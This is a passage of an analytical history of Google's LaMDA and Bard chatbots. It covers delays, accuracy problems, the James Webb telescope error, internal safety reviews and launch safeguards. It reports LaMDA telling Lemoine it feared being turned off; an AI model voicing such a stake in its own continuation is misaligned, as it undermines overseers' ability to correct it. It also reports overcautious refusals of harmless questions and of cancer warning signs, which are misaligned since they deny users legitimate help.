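That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of search, and Shah and Bender thought that a single written answer served few of them well. One of their examples is a tenant asking, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" On the web, the tenant can find government offices, charities and predatory companies. A single paragraph assembled from some of these sources hides the range that a list would show.

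Another example is a request for the number of a 24-hour nurse line in the United States, where the right number depends on the caller's insurance or hospital. Many web pages include an invitation for "you" to call at any hour, and a model could repeat it without mentioning who "you" are. Bender had a similar experience when she and a friend waited on hold for a long time to reach a nurse, who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan (University of Washington, 2022).

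These examples are stronger than the technical argument because better accuracy alone would not resolve them. The nurse line's number is useless to the caller, even though it may be genuine and the linked page may support it. The answer would then meet the standards for accuracy and citation support described earlier.

One reply is that a chatbot can ask which insurer the caller has, as a librarian would. Shah and Bender thought this would take "science-fiction level advances". Later chatbots can ask such questions, although a user who doesn't know that the insurer matters still depends on the chatbot to raise it. Shah and Bender also saw no evidence that anyone had asked for an answering machine like this, and called the idea a technologist's dream. ChatGPT's popularity later that year largely showed that people did want one, but not whether the tenant facing eviction is better off with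 a single answer.

The two sides partly agreed. Metzler and colleagues wanted answers to show their sources and cover several points of view. Shah and Bender accepted that a dialogue system could help with simple lookups if it was open about its limits, its sources and the commercial forces that shape its results. But they worried that even in a simple lookup, a confident wrong answer could injure someone, for example if a user asked how many drinks are safe after taking the painkiller OxyContin.

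### AI Test Kitchen

Google's first public trial of LaMDA avoided such questions almost entirely. At the I/O conference in May 2022, Pichai (2022) announced an improved model, LaMDA 2, and an app called AI Test Kitchen that would let people outside Google try it. Thousands of employees had already tested LaMDA, and Pichai said their work had reduced inaccurate or offensive replies, but he gave no figures. On 25 August, Google began admitting small groups of Americans who had asked for access (SiliconANGLE, 2022). It extended access to Australia in October.

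The app offered three tasks. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA described it. In "List It", the user gave a goal and LaMDA broke it into steps. In "Talk About It", the user could chat with LaMDA only about dogs. Pichai told the conference that if he asked about cricket, the model would steer the conversation back to dogs.

Narrow tasks reduce risk partly by changing what counts as a mistake. A description of an imaginary place contains few facts to get wrong. Dogs are a small enough subject that testers can try many of the likely questions beforehand, and few errors would do much harm. The demos also reduced risk by limiting what users could type and how long conversations lasted. A reporter for Gizmodo Australia could type only one prompt in "Imagine It" before having to choose from suggestions, and the dog conversation ended after five or six turns. In that conversation,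 LaMDA was playing a tennis ball. The reporter couldn't get it to talk about cats, but later got it to say it was a dog.

"List It" was riskier because it accepted any goal. The same reporter asked it whether Donald Trump had paid his taxes and how to delete a Twitter account, and judged its steps for deleting the account fairly accurate.

Google added other protections besides the tasks. Chung (2022), in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*, described expert testers who had attacked the system. They found that LaMDA could stereotype people by gender or culture, and that it sometimes failed to answer harmless questions because it could not tell them from hostile ones. Filters blocked sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content, along with personal information. Chung wrote that these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

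Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. The "untrue" ratings gave Google some evidence about accuracy, but only for errors that users noticed, and mostly on harmless subjects that Google had chosen to keep the trial safe. The trial was therefore a poor test of whether LaMDA was ready for Search. A low rate of untrue replies about dogs, for example, would have been weak evidence of how it would handle a question about medicine.

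### Blake Lemoine and a model that speaks as a person

LaMDA became famous in June 2022, between the announcement of AI Test Kitchen and its opening, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that it was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He had submitted transcripts of conversations as evidence. In one, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the chatbot said it believed it was a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off.

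Google put Lemoine on paid leave and dismissed him in July. It said it had investigated his claims, found them baseless, and was disciplining him for leaking confidential information. It also objected that he had tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and spoken to members of a congressional committee, Fortune (2022) reported. Prominent AI researchers overwhelmingly agreed with Google that LaMDA was not sentient.

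The way Google built LaMDA explains how it could produce such statements. Cheng and Thoppilan showed that a single greeting was enough to make it answer as Mount Everest, so a conversation could also lead it to play a thinking machine. Half of its pretraining text was conversation between people, who often talk about their fears. The research loop offered little protection because it exempted statements about the character LaMDA was playing, which presumably included "I am afraid of being turned off."

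Google had advertised this ability a year earlier, in the 2021 demonstration where the paper aeroplane called its questioner "my good friend" and Pluto complained of being under-appreciated (The Next Web, 2021). Everyone knew this was a performance, so nobody took Pluto's complaint as evidence of feelings. Lemoine's case showed that the same fluency could convince an engineer who worked on the system that it had feelings, so ordinary users might well believe a false statement about a medicine. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the controversy also led executives to drop a public release they had been considering.

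### The reasons Google gave its staff

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At an all-hands meeting in mid-December, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA "for a while". Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered, and CNBC reported their remarks.

Dean's main argument was about reputation. Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", in the words that Entrepreneur quoted. He accepted that chatbots met a real need, but warned that they invent things when they are unsure. His example, in 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022), was a chatbot telling someone that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. (Few people would fall for that one. The errors that worry a search company are those that sound right.)

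An error rate that is acceptable for a start-up's chatbot can be too high for Google's. Suppose each chatbot gives a false answer to 1 question in 20. The start-up's users lose some confidence in a new product. Google's users may also lose confidence in the search engine they have relied on for years, which brings in more than half of Alphabet's revenue. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022) reported this worry about Google's more trusted products.

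Dean still wanted language models to feature more prominently in real products, instead of working "under the covers" as they already did in Search. Pichai told staff that 2023 would be a turning point for AI in conversation and search, and that Google needed to be both bold and responsible.

### The researchers who wanted a release

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of LaMDA's creators, began pressing Google to release it around 2020, long before ChatGPT, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article also published by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Their chatbot could debate philosophy, chat about television and make puns about cows and horses. They told colleagues that it could change how people searched the internet and used computers. Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims* adds that they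 wanted to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and add it to Google Assistant. Executives refused both requests, citing Google's principles on safety and fairness, and the two researchers eventually left in frustration.

Their case had some force. A research chatbot with clear warnings would have shown Google how people used it, which a conversation about dogs could not, and would have carried less risk than putting the model into Search. But their own paper weakens the case for a product that people would use to find facts. In Google's own test, nearly 27% of the finished LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world lacked support from authoritative sources.

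Shazeer later returned to Google. By February 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Dean together, they were co-leading work on the Gemini models.

### Caution or self-protection?

The reputational argument is both cautious and commercial, since withholding an unreliable chatbot protects users from false answers and Google from blame for them. Google may have feared that LaMDA would mislead people, embarrass the company, or reduce its income from search advertising, and comparing these three fears is more useful than separating cautious motives from commercial ones.

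The advertising explanation is plausible, because a direct answer gives people less reason to click. But it doesn't fit well with the two things executives refused. A public demonstration of a chatbot that made puns would hardly have threatened search advertising, and Google Assistant's spoken replies come without a page of results. Accounts of the December meeting don't mention lost advertising either, although executives might have avoided the subject in front of thousands of employees.

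Fear of embarrassment is better supported as an explanation, because people on both sides of the argument describe it. Dean gave reputation as a reason for waiting. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, independently blamed public relations concerns in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. He also mentioned Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users got to post racist messages within a day. Concern for users was probably genuine too, given how often LaMDA was wrong. But Google had also forced out prominent researchers who were studying the risks of language models, as Fortune (2023) noted, which counts against the view that preventing harm came first. On this evidence, fear for Google's reputation best explains the delay, and LaMDA's unreliability made that fear reasonable.

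Google's internal records could help test this conclusion. If reviewers set a maximum rate of false answers and LaMDA exceeded it, that would make it much more likely that Google was being cautious for users' sake. The kinds of errors they discussed would also matter. A company worried mainly about its reputation would concentrate on racist remarks, which make headlines, rather than errors such as a wrong opening year for a museum, which rarely do. The filters in AI Test Kitchen fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence because software can detect an offensive word far more easily than a false date.

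Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, and ran it on a smaller version of LaMDA, even though larger versions had been clearly better at groundedness. This suggests that Google released Bard more because waiting had become riskier than because the model made fewer errors. However, Mustafa Suleyman, a former Google executive who now runs Microsoft's AI division, claims in ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'* that Google nearly launched LaMDA before OpenAI released its chatbot. If plans from before 30 November 2022 show that Google had already scheduled a public launch for early 2023, the argument from timing would be much weaker.

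## The announcement of Bard and the dispute over its readiness, November 2022 to March 2023

### ChatGPT and the "code red"

Like Suleyman, former insider Blake Lemoine said that Google had planned to release LaMDA in 2022, and that it meant to open it fully to the public at the end of that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Both men had inside knowledge, but Suleyman now works for a competitor and Google had dismissed Lemoine, so neither is a neutral witness. A planned date also wouldn't show what standard the product had to meet. Better evidence about the standard suggests that Google lowered it after ChatGPT appeared.

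ChatGPT gained more than a million users in its first five days. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation also published in Insurance Journal, reported that by December 2022 Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red" and become more willing to take risks. Many outlets said Pichai issued the code red, but he later denied doing so. Google also sought help from its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from running the company in 2019. The *New York Times* reported that Google had proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing the potential harms of new AI products.

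For years, Google employees had been sending memos about adding chat to Search. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out as co-leader of its ethical AI team, thought the company had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT supplied one by threatening its core business. Gebru had reason to be critical, but her account fits what executives had told their own staff about reputation. Three years later, Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive had declared a "code red" of his own about Google.

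Pichai announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023. Microsoft, which had recently invested about $10 billion in OpenAI, had planned an event for the next day to unveil a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. Peers, in *What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals*, thought the timing was surely no coincidence, and Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* describes the announcement as rushed. Microsoft had already released a version of Bing to the public, while Google had a blog post, a short animation and a testing programme that was only starting that week. This supports both accounts, because Google would probably have waited until people could use Bard if it had been free to choose the date.

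Pichai denied that Bard was a knee-jerk reaction and pointed to Google's long work on AI. LaMDA's forerunner does date from January 2020, but the announcement of Bard could still have been hurried.

### What Pichai promised on 6 February

In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) introduced Bard as an "experimental conversational AI service, powered by LaMDA". Google would release it first to trusted testers outside the company, then to the public "in the coming weeks". He suggested that people might use Bard to explain discoveries from NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, or to learn about the best strikers in football and then get drills to practise.

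Pichai wrote that Bard "draws on information from the web to provide fresh, high-quality responses". The word "fresh" suggests that Bard would look things up while answering, as LaMDA did in its research loop, though any model trained on web pages draws on the web in one sense. Pichai didn't explain how Bard would use the web or promise that replies would link to their sources, so readers of the post couldn't tell whether Bard would have a page to check its statements against or only what it had retained from training.

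Pichai was more open about the model's size. He said Google would start with a "lightweight" version of LaMDA because it needed much less computing power, which would let more people use Bard and send feedback. He didn't mention that a smaller model might be less accurate. In Google's own tests, the smaller versions of LaMDA had been almost as safe as the largest but clearly worse at groundedness. Pichai didn't give the number of parameters, so readers couldn't estimate from his post how much accuracy would be lost.

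The post's main commitment on accuracy was that Google would combine outside feedback with its own testing to make sure Bard's replies met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". The LaMDA paper had listed the same three aims in the same order, and had given each a definition, a procedure for crowdworkers and a percentage. Pichai gave no percentages, so a "high bar" for groundedness could have meant 75% or 99%. He did give a rough release date, so the public would be able to tell whether Bard was late, but not whether it met Google's standard.

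Pichai discussed Search separately. He wrote that people often turn to Google for quick facts, such as how many keys a piano has. He expected AI to help more with questions that have no single right answer, such as whether the piano or the guitar is easier to learn. This is a sensible division for a technology that is fluent but unreliable, although an answer about learning the piano will also contain facts, such as how long beginners usually take. Google didn't follow this division when it advertised Bard with a factual question about a telescope's discoveries, which Bard answered incorrectly.

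### The telescope error

Google's animation, which it also posted on Twitter, showed a user asking Bard which new discoveries from the James Webb telescope they could tell their nine-year-old about. Bard replied with three points. The first two concerned a group of galaxies nicknamed "green peas" and galaxies that are 13 billion years old, and Howell (2023) judged both correct in *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*. The third credited the telescope with "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system" (quoted in The Verge, *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo*, 2023).

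Astronomers had taken such a picture long before the Webb telescope's launch in December 2021. NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010) credits the first one to the Very Large Telescope in Chile, which photographed a planet about five times as massive as Jupiter in 2004. The planet orbits a brown dwarf, an object too large to be a planet and too small to shine like a star. The astronomers watched the two objects for a year to see whether they moved through the sky together, and confirmed the planet in 2005, according to a press release from ESO, the European observatory that runs the telescope.

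Very little editing can turn a correct source into Bard's sentence. In September 2022, NASA (2022) announced that astronomers had used Webb "for the first time" to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system, under the headline "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World". "Its" limits the claim to Webb's own record. Without it, the headline would suggest that no telescope had done this before. Even the weaker claim that Webb was the first telescope *in space* to do it would have been false, since the Hubble telescope had already captured such images, as Landau (2022) noted for NASA.

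There is no evidence that Bard used this announcement, and a model can falsely call something a "first" without any source. But the example shows why retrieval only partly prevents such errors. A request to explain something to a child invites a system to leave out qualifications, and here the qualification "for Webb" would have made the sentence true. A system could retrieve NASA's page, shorten it badly and link to it. A hurried reader who followed the link would find "first", "Webb" and a distant planet, and might conclude that the answer was correct. A careful reader using the attribution test by Rashkin and colleagues would catch the error, because NASA's page does not support the statement that Webb took the first such picture ever.

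TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* defended Bard by arguing that its sentence was ambiguous. "The very first pictures of a planet" could mean the first pictures of one particular planet, which Webb might well have taken. TechCabal suggested LHS 475 b, a planet almost exactly the size of the Earth. But Webb can't have photographed LHS 475 b, since Howell explains that the telescope can only photograph very large planets that orbit far from their stars. The first planet Webb photographed was HIP 65426 b, a gas giant.

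The defence also fails for HIP 65426 b. According to ESA's *Webb takes its first exoplanet image* (2022), astronomers discovered the planet in 2017 with an instrument on the Very Large Telescope that finds planets by photographing them, so Webb's pictures of it were not the first. Bard's sentence is true only if it means that these were the first pictures Webb itself had taken of such a planet. Few parents would read it that way, and a nine-year-old would almost certainly think that no other telescope had photographed such a planet before Webb.

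Google picked this example for an advertisement, and companies normally pick good ones, so one false statement out of three can't be treated as an error rate. The mistake reveals more about Google's checking than about how often Bard was wrong. Someone at Google could have looked up the claim in a minute, and Olson (2023) reported in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that social media users were quick to recommend googling it. Google's spokesperson said the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting with its trusted testers that week, after it had already advertised Bard's answers.

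### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Reuters reported the error on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before Google held an event in Paris to show more of its AI work. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and closed down 7.68%, according to *How Bard's goof up cost Google over $100 billion in market value* (Zee Business, 2023). *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) put the company's value in the previous week at $1.35 trillion, and 7.68% of that is about $104 billion. This was a fall in the market value of the shares, not a loss of cash or sales.

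The Reuters report that TechCentral carried attributed the fall in Alphabet's shares from the start to both Bard's wrong answer about a planet and an event that "failed to dazzle". Many headlines blamed only the answer. At the event, in Paris, Google gave no details of how or when it would build Bard into Search. Fast Company Middle East adds that one executive couldn't demonstrate a new feature of Google Lens, the company's image search tool, because she couldn't find the phone it was on. Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before, and its shares rose about 3% as Alphabet's fell.

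Investors therefore learned several things within about a day, and it is impossible to tell from the closing price alone how much each one mattered. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, thought that Google had fallen behind on putting AI into search, then scrambled to catch up, and that the scramble produced the wrong answer. On this view, the error mattered as a sign that Google was behind and rushing. That is more plausible than the idea that the error itself reduced Google's value by $100 billion, since a mistake about astronomy would hardly have cost the company any advertising. King Lip, chief strategist at Baker Avenue Wealth Management, also thought the worry was about Microsoft, but warned that it might be overblown because Bing was still far behind Google.

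Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors. The researcher Dmitri Brereton found answers that were incomplete, poorly sourced or wrong, and Fortune (2023) describes a faulty summary of the clothing company Gap's financial results. Microsoft's shares rose before anyone had publicised Bing's mistakes, so the rise doesn't show that investors didn't care about errors. The comparison with Bard is better evidence that how quickly an error is noticed depends on the audience. Reporters and investors can miss a wrong figure from a company's accounts for days, whereas astronomers spotted Bard's error about a planet almost at once.

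Google employees called the announcement "rushed," "botched," and "un-Googley" on Memegen, an internal forum for jokes and complaints, according to Business Insider India's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023). One popular post also attacked the previous month's layoffs and asked Pichai to return to a long-term outlook. Employees continued to complain at a company meeting on 2 March, where they questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, about Google's plans for AI and search (Mollman, 2023).

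### Employees test and correct Bard

A week after the Paris event, Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each trying to find Bard's weaknesses. In his memo, reported by CMSWire, he stressed that being first is not always what matters and that Google should develop the product responsibly. By the March launch, 80,000 employees had taken part, according to the later memo in Business Today (2023).

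Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Search, asked employees to rewrite Bard's bad answers. "Bard learns best by example," according to the instructions. Employees were to choose subjects they understood well, replace what was wrong, and keep the tone polite and neutral. They were also not to encourage the idea that Bard was a person or had feelings, an understandable concern after the Lemoine affair. 9to5Google reported that those who helped would receive a badge on their internal profiles.

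This resembles the way crowdworkers had corrected LaMDA's statements, but an engineer who knows about databases can spot a plausible error about them that a crowdworker's quick search would miss. The method improves answers mainly where the testers have expertise, and Google's employees probably know far more about software than about kidney disease or eviction law. Correcting a reply about one telescope also may not fix the answer to a question about another.

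Correcting Bard's answers also doesn't show how often it is wrong. If testers rewrite 100 wrong answers, Google gains 100 good training examples, but to measure the error rate it would need to ask the corrected model new questions and count the errors. Google may have done this privately, but it didn't publish a count with the launch, although Pichai's promise of a high bar for groundedness depended on one.

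### The warnings and the risk evaluation

In April 2023, a month after Bard opened to the public, Bloomberg reported what some of these testers had found, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One employee had called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or made glaring mistakes on simple questions of fact.

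These remarks are alarming, but it is hard to estimate Bard's failure rate from them. Google had asked testers to look for failures, and anyone who does that for hours will find some in any chatbot. Bloomberg didn't report how many questions the testers asked or how many answers were good, and 18 people are a tiny share of Google's workforce. The diving and flying examples still matter because they break two of LaMDA's standards at once. Google's safety rules had covered instructions for dangerous activities, so even a model that had no information about diving should have learned to refer the user to an instructor.

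Jen Gennai led AI governance at Google, including the responsible innovation group, which checks products against the company's AI principles. In March 2023, members of her team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard could cause harm and was not ready for release. Gennai overruled the evaluation, according to people with knowledge of the events who spoke to Bloomberg, and Google opened access to Bard shortly afterwards.

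Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the expanded list to a group of senior leaders from Google's research, product and business teams. By her account, those leaders approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and suitable disclaimers. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that work on it. Bloomberg also found people inside Google who thought that the company had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

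In her statement, Gennai disputes who made the decision but doesn't deny that her team had advised against a launch. She leaves open whether the senior group saw the reviewers' conclusion or only their list of risks. Leaders who read only that Bard might give dangerous diving advice could reasonably ask for better safeguards and proceed, but if they had also read "not ready", they would have to explain why they disagreed with their own reviewers. If the senior group saw both, it knowingly took a risk that it thought it could manage. If Gennai passed on only the list, then "overruled" is a fair description of what she did. The original evaluation and the document she sent to the senior group would settle this.

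The reviewers had judged whether Bard could cause harm, so the claim that it was safer than its competitors did not address their findings, even if true. Bard could be safer than ChatGPT and still give a diver dangerous advice.

Other details in the report suggest that the reviewers were in a weak position. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in a few sensitive areas and in Google's cloud business. Workers said that Google had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. The January layoffs had also removed at least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programmes. However, Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, saw "some positive changes" coming out of the code red. One former employee said that before the code red, engineers had struggled even to get access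 to Google's most advanced models.

### What the word "experiment" changed

According to the employees who spoke to Bloomberg, Google's leaders had decided in December that the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Google scores products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for release. At a meeting that month, Gennai told the responsible innovation group that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough instead of 99%.

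Bloomberg didn't explain how Google calculates these scores, so 80% does not necessarily mean that 20 answers in 100 were biased. Still, Google was clearly willing to accept a lower score to move faster, without any new evidence that bias did less harm. Bloomberg also reported no minimum score for factual accuracy. If Google had one, it would be the most useful number for judging Pichai's promise about groundedness.

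Reviewers of an ordinary release ask whether the product is good enough. As Gennai's statement describes it, leaders considering an experimental release asked whether they could limit and manage the faults while Google continued to improve the product. A known weakness that might have delayed an ordinary release then becomes a reason to add a disclaimer or another safeguard. The evaluation by Gennai's team would have been a strong argument against opening Bard in March by the ordinary standard, but leaders who treated the release as experimental could accept most of the findings and still approve it.

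There is a good case for releasing imperfect systems in this way, because ordinary users ask questions that no tester would think of. Some researchers also share OpenAI's view that public release is the only way to assess harm in the real world. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's, but that two years of feedback from people had given it a real advantage. Pichai made a similar argument to staff at the launch. He warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023) and said that user feedback was essential to improving Bard.

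Google described Bard as an experiment but didn't announce what result would count as failure, such as an error rate at which it would withdraw Bard or restrict the subjects it would discuss. In AI Test Kitchen, an earlier experiment, Google had limited what people could ask. When Bard opened on 21 March 2023, Google mainly limited access instead. Adults in the United States and Britain joined a waiting list, and those admitted could ask about almost anything, including scuba diving. The waiting list reduced the number of people who might receive a dangerous answer, but it didn't reduce the risk to each user, whose protection depended on the safeguards and warnings Google had built into Bard.

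## Bard in public use, from experiment to assistant, March 2023 to February 2024

### "Bard is not search"

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023 and called it an experiment, the label its leaders had approved. Hsiao and Collins described it as "a direct interface to an LLM" (large language model) and illustrated their post with the reply in which Bard got the houseplant's Latin name wrong. They suggested asking it for tips on reading more books, an outline for a blog post or a simple explanation of quantum physics. Reading tips and blog outlines leave little room for factual errors, but a beginner may not notice if an explanation of physics is badly wrong.

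Google had already presented this positioning to its own staff. At the company meeting on 2 March, an employee asked why the first big use of language models, which are poor at sticking to facts, should be Search, "which at its heart is about finding true information". Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that "Bard is not search", according to Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. He called Bard a creative companion, but conceded that Google couldn't stop people from trying to use it like search.

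Google put some distance between Bard and Search. Bard had its own website, and Sun Journal reported that Google would not immediately promote it prominently through Search. But a box that accepts any question looks a lot like a search engine, especially with Google's name on it. The BBC's *Bard*, a guide for new users, said in a picture caption that readers could ask Bard questions "like Google search".

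### Whether Bard looked things up

In February, Pichai had written that Bard drew on the web to give "fresh" responses, but reports at the launch disagreed about whether it did. The BBC said Bard used up-to-date information from the internet to answer questions. MIT Technology Review's reporter, who had seen a demonstration at Google's London offices the day before, wrote that Bard did not look up search results and that the model generated everything itself. That report, also published by SecurityInfoWatch as *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), is the more specific of the two because it contrasts Bard with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which did search.

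Other evidence suggests that Bard could reach some current information, at least eventually. A librarian writing for Singapore Management University Libraries asked it when the latest earthquake in Japan had happened. Bard gave the correct time of one that had struck only a few hours earlier, too recently to be in its training data. Yet in the autumn of 2023 Dominik Rabiej, a senior product manager for Bard, was still telling users in a private chat group that it "is not looking up stuff and summarizing it for you". Bloomberg first reported his remarks, and Search Engine Journal repeated them in *Google Employees Raise Doubts About Bard*.

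These accounts are consistent if Bard launched with few or no lookups and Google later added them for some kinds of question, while the model kept answering the rest from what it had learned in training. By July 2024, Google described retrieval from Search as a normal part of how the chatbot wrote its answers. On this evidence, Pichai's word "fresh" described later versions better than the one people first used.

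Users could rarely tell which kind of answer they were getting. According to Google's list of common questions, which the librarian quoted, Bard cited a web page if it quoted from it at length, and might also cite the source of computer code. A fact that Bard had looked up and paraphrased could therefore appear without a link, just as a made-up one could. Google had trained LaMDA's research loop, by contrast, to attach sources.

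### The safeguards at launch

Bard offered three versions of each reply, called drafts. Krawczyk told MIT Technology Review that a single answer carries a "sense of authoritativeness", and that Google knew Bard had limitations on facts. Drafts can expose a guess, because a model that doesn't know a fact often guesses differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. During a demonstration for The Verge, whose report The Verge Today reproduces, Bard invented three different figures for the maximum load of a washing machine, all wrong, but gave the right one when asked again. Eli Collins admitted that the model was "hallucinating the load capacity", and blamed the many numbers associated with the question.

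A user who compared those drafts would have learned that they were unreliable, but would still not have known how much laundry to load. Comparing drafts is also little help in spotting a popular misconception, since all three will probably repeat it. Hsiao and Collins presented the drafts as a choice of starting points, which is how someone writing a party invitation would use them, and nothing in their description would prompt a user to check the drafts for contradictions.

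The "Google it" button suggested search queries and opened Search in a new tab. Users who clicked it could catch any error that a good web page contradicted. In Krawczyk's demonstration, Bard wrote an invitation to a children's party at Gym World in San Rafael, California, including the street address. Krawczyk often drove past the place but didn't know the street name, so he clicked the button and found that the address was correct. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, said the company wanted people to confirm things "if they're not sure", but people who feel sure about a plausible error are unlikely to check it.

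Google also limited how many times a user could reply in one conversation. It wouldn't disclose the limit but said the number would start low. Microsoft had imposed a similar cap after its chatbot compared one reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade another to divorce his wife, according to Fortune (2023). Models are more likely to go wrong in long conversations, so a cap reduces strange behaviour and some contradictions, such as LaMDA's about Yuri Gagarin and the moon. It doesn't prevent errors in the first answer, which is the only answer many factual questions need.

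Refusing to answer was the only safeguard that could keep a false answer from the user altogether. In the demonstration, Bard declined to explain how to spot signs of cancer. "Bard is not a doctor," Krawczyk said. The refusal also withheld useful information, such as the lists of common warning signs that many reliable websites publish. Google could accept this because Search still answered medical questions. But a chatbot can't refuse every question whose answer matters to somebody, because it would have little left to do.

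Google published a fuller list of weaknesses in a document it kept updating. The July 2024 version, *An overview of the Gemini app* by Manyika and Hsiao, lists six: inaccurate answers, bias from the training data, failure to show a range of views, replies that suggest the chatbot has feelings, mistaken refusals or approvals, and vulnerability to users who try to break its protections. They acknowledge that the chatbot had invented a book title and misdescribed its own training, but they give no error rates.

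Manyika and Hsiao are more precise about retrieval, identifying three points at which an error can enter. The model may send Search a bad query, misread the results, or misuse a correct result when it writes the reply. For the Harbour Museum, that could mean searching for the wrong museum, mistaking the year of a renovation for the opening year, or finding 1931 and attaching it to the café. They add that the chatbot's replies should not be used to judge the performance of the tools behind it. That is fair to Search as engineering, but it also protects Search's reputation from the chatbot's mistakes, which Google had worried about since before the launch.

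### New models, and code for arithmetic

Google moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2 in May 2023. Search Engine Land's *Google updates Bard to improve math, logic responses* reported that Google had already used advances from the earlier PaLM models to improve Bard's handling of word problems and multi-step sums. In a post about the May changes on Google's Malaysian blog, Hsiao (2023) still called Bard an experiment and said it had given her ideas for teaching fractions to her seven-year-old.

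Programs that predict text are poorly suited to arithmetic. *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) gave the example of finding the prime factors of 15,683,615. Clearly, 5 is a factor because the number ends in 5, but no pattern in the wording of the question makes the other two, 151 and 20,773, likely. Reversing the word "Lollipop" is similarly difficult because language models usually process text in chunks of several letters.

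Their solution, which they called implicit code execution, had four steps:

1. Bard identifies a question that computation might help with.
2. It writes a short program to do the work.
3. The system runs the program in the background.
4. Bard uses the result to write its reply.

The program can find the prime factors by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on until nothing remains to divide. Bard still predicts text when it writes the program, but this prediction is much easier because many textbooks explain how to factorise a number, and the same instructions work for any number. Unlike LaMDA's calculator, a program can also sort a list, count letters or repeat a calculation for each year of a savings plan.

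Krawczyk and Subramanya reported that the method improved accuracy on Google's internal sets of computation problems by about 30%. They didn't give the starting score or say whether the gain was relative or in percentage points. If Bard had been getting 50% right, a relative gain of 30% would bring it to 65%, and a gain of 30 percentage points would bring it to 80%. The figure applies only to problems that a computer can calculate, not to factual questions such as what year a museum opened.

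They also listed ways the method could fail. Bard might write no code, write the wrong code, or leave the result out of its reply. The first failure resembles what probably happened when LaMDA got the subtraction about apples wrong despite having a calculator. A fourth possibility is that the code runs correctly but Bard has misunderstood the question. One of Google's own examples was "Calculate the growth rate of my savings", which a program can't do properly without knowing whether the user added money during the year.

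In September, *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) announced an updated PaLM 2 and promised "even greater quality and accuracy", but gave no figure for either. Google had used reinforcement learning to make the model "more intuitive and imaginative". In the usual procedure, as Manyika and Hsiao explain, people compare replies and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. This favours true answers only as far as the people comparing replies can recognise them, a weakness that LaMDA's quality scores shared.

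### The double-check button

On 19 September 2023, Google rebuilt the "Google it" button so that Bard would help check its own replies. When a user clicked it, Bard assessed whether web content supported each statement in its reply, then highlighted some statements in green or orange and left others plain. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, part of a collection of design examples, lists the progress messages that users saw in a later version, from searching on Google to evaluating the statements and preparing the results. The table gives the meaning of each result from Google's help page and uses the fictional Harbour Museum, which opened in 1931, to show how the check could go wrong in each case.

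| Highlight | What it meant | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that was likely similar to the statement | "It opened in 1913" turns green because a blog has swapped the digits |
| Orange | Search found content that was likely different, or found nothing relevant | "It opened in 1931" turns orange because no page gives the year |
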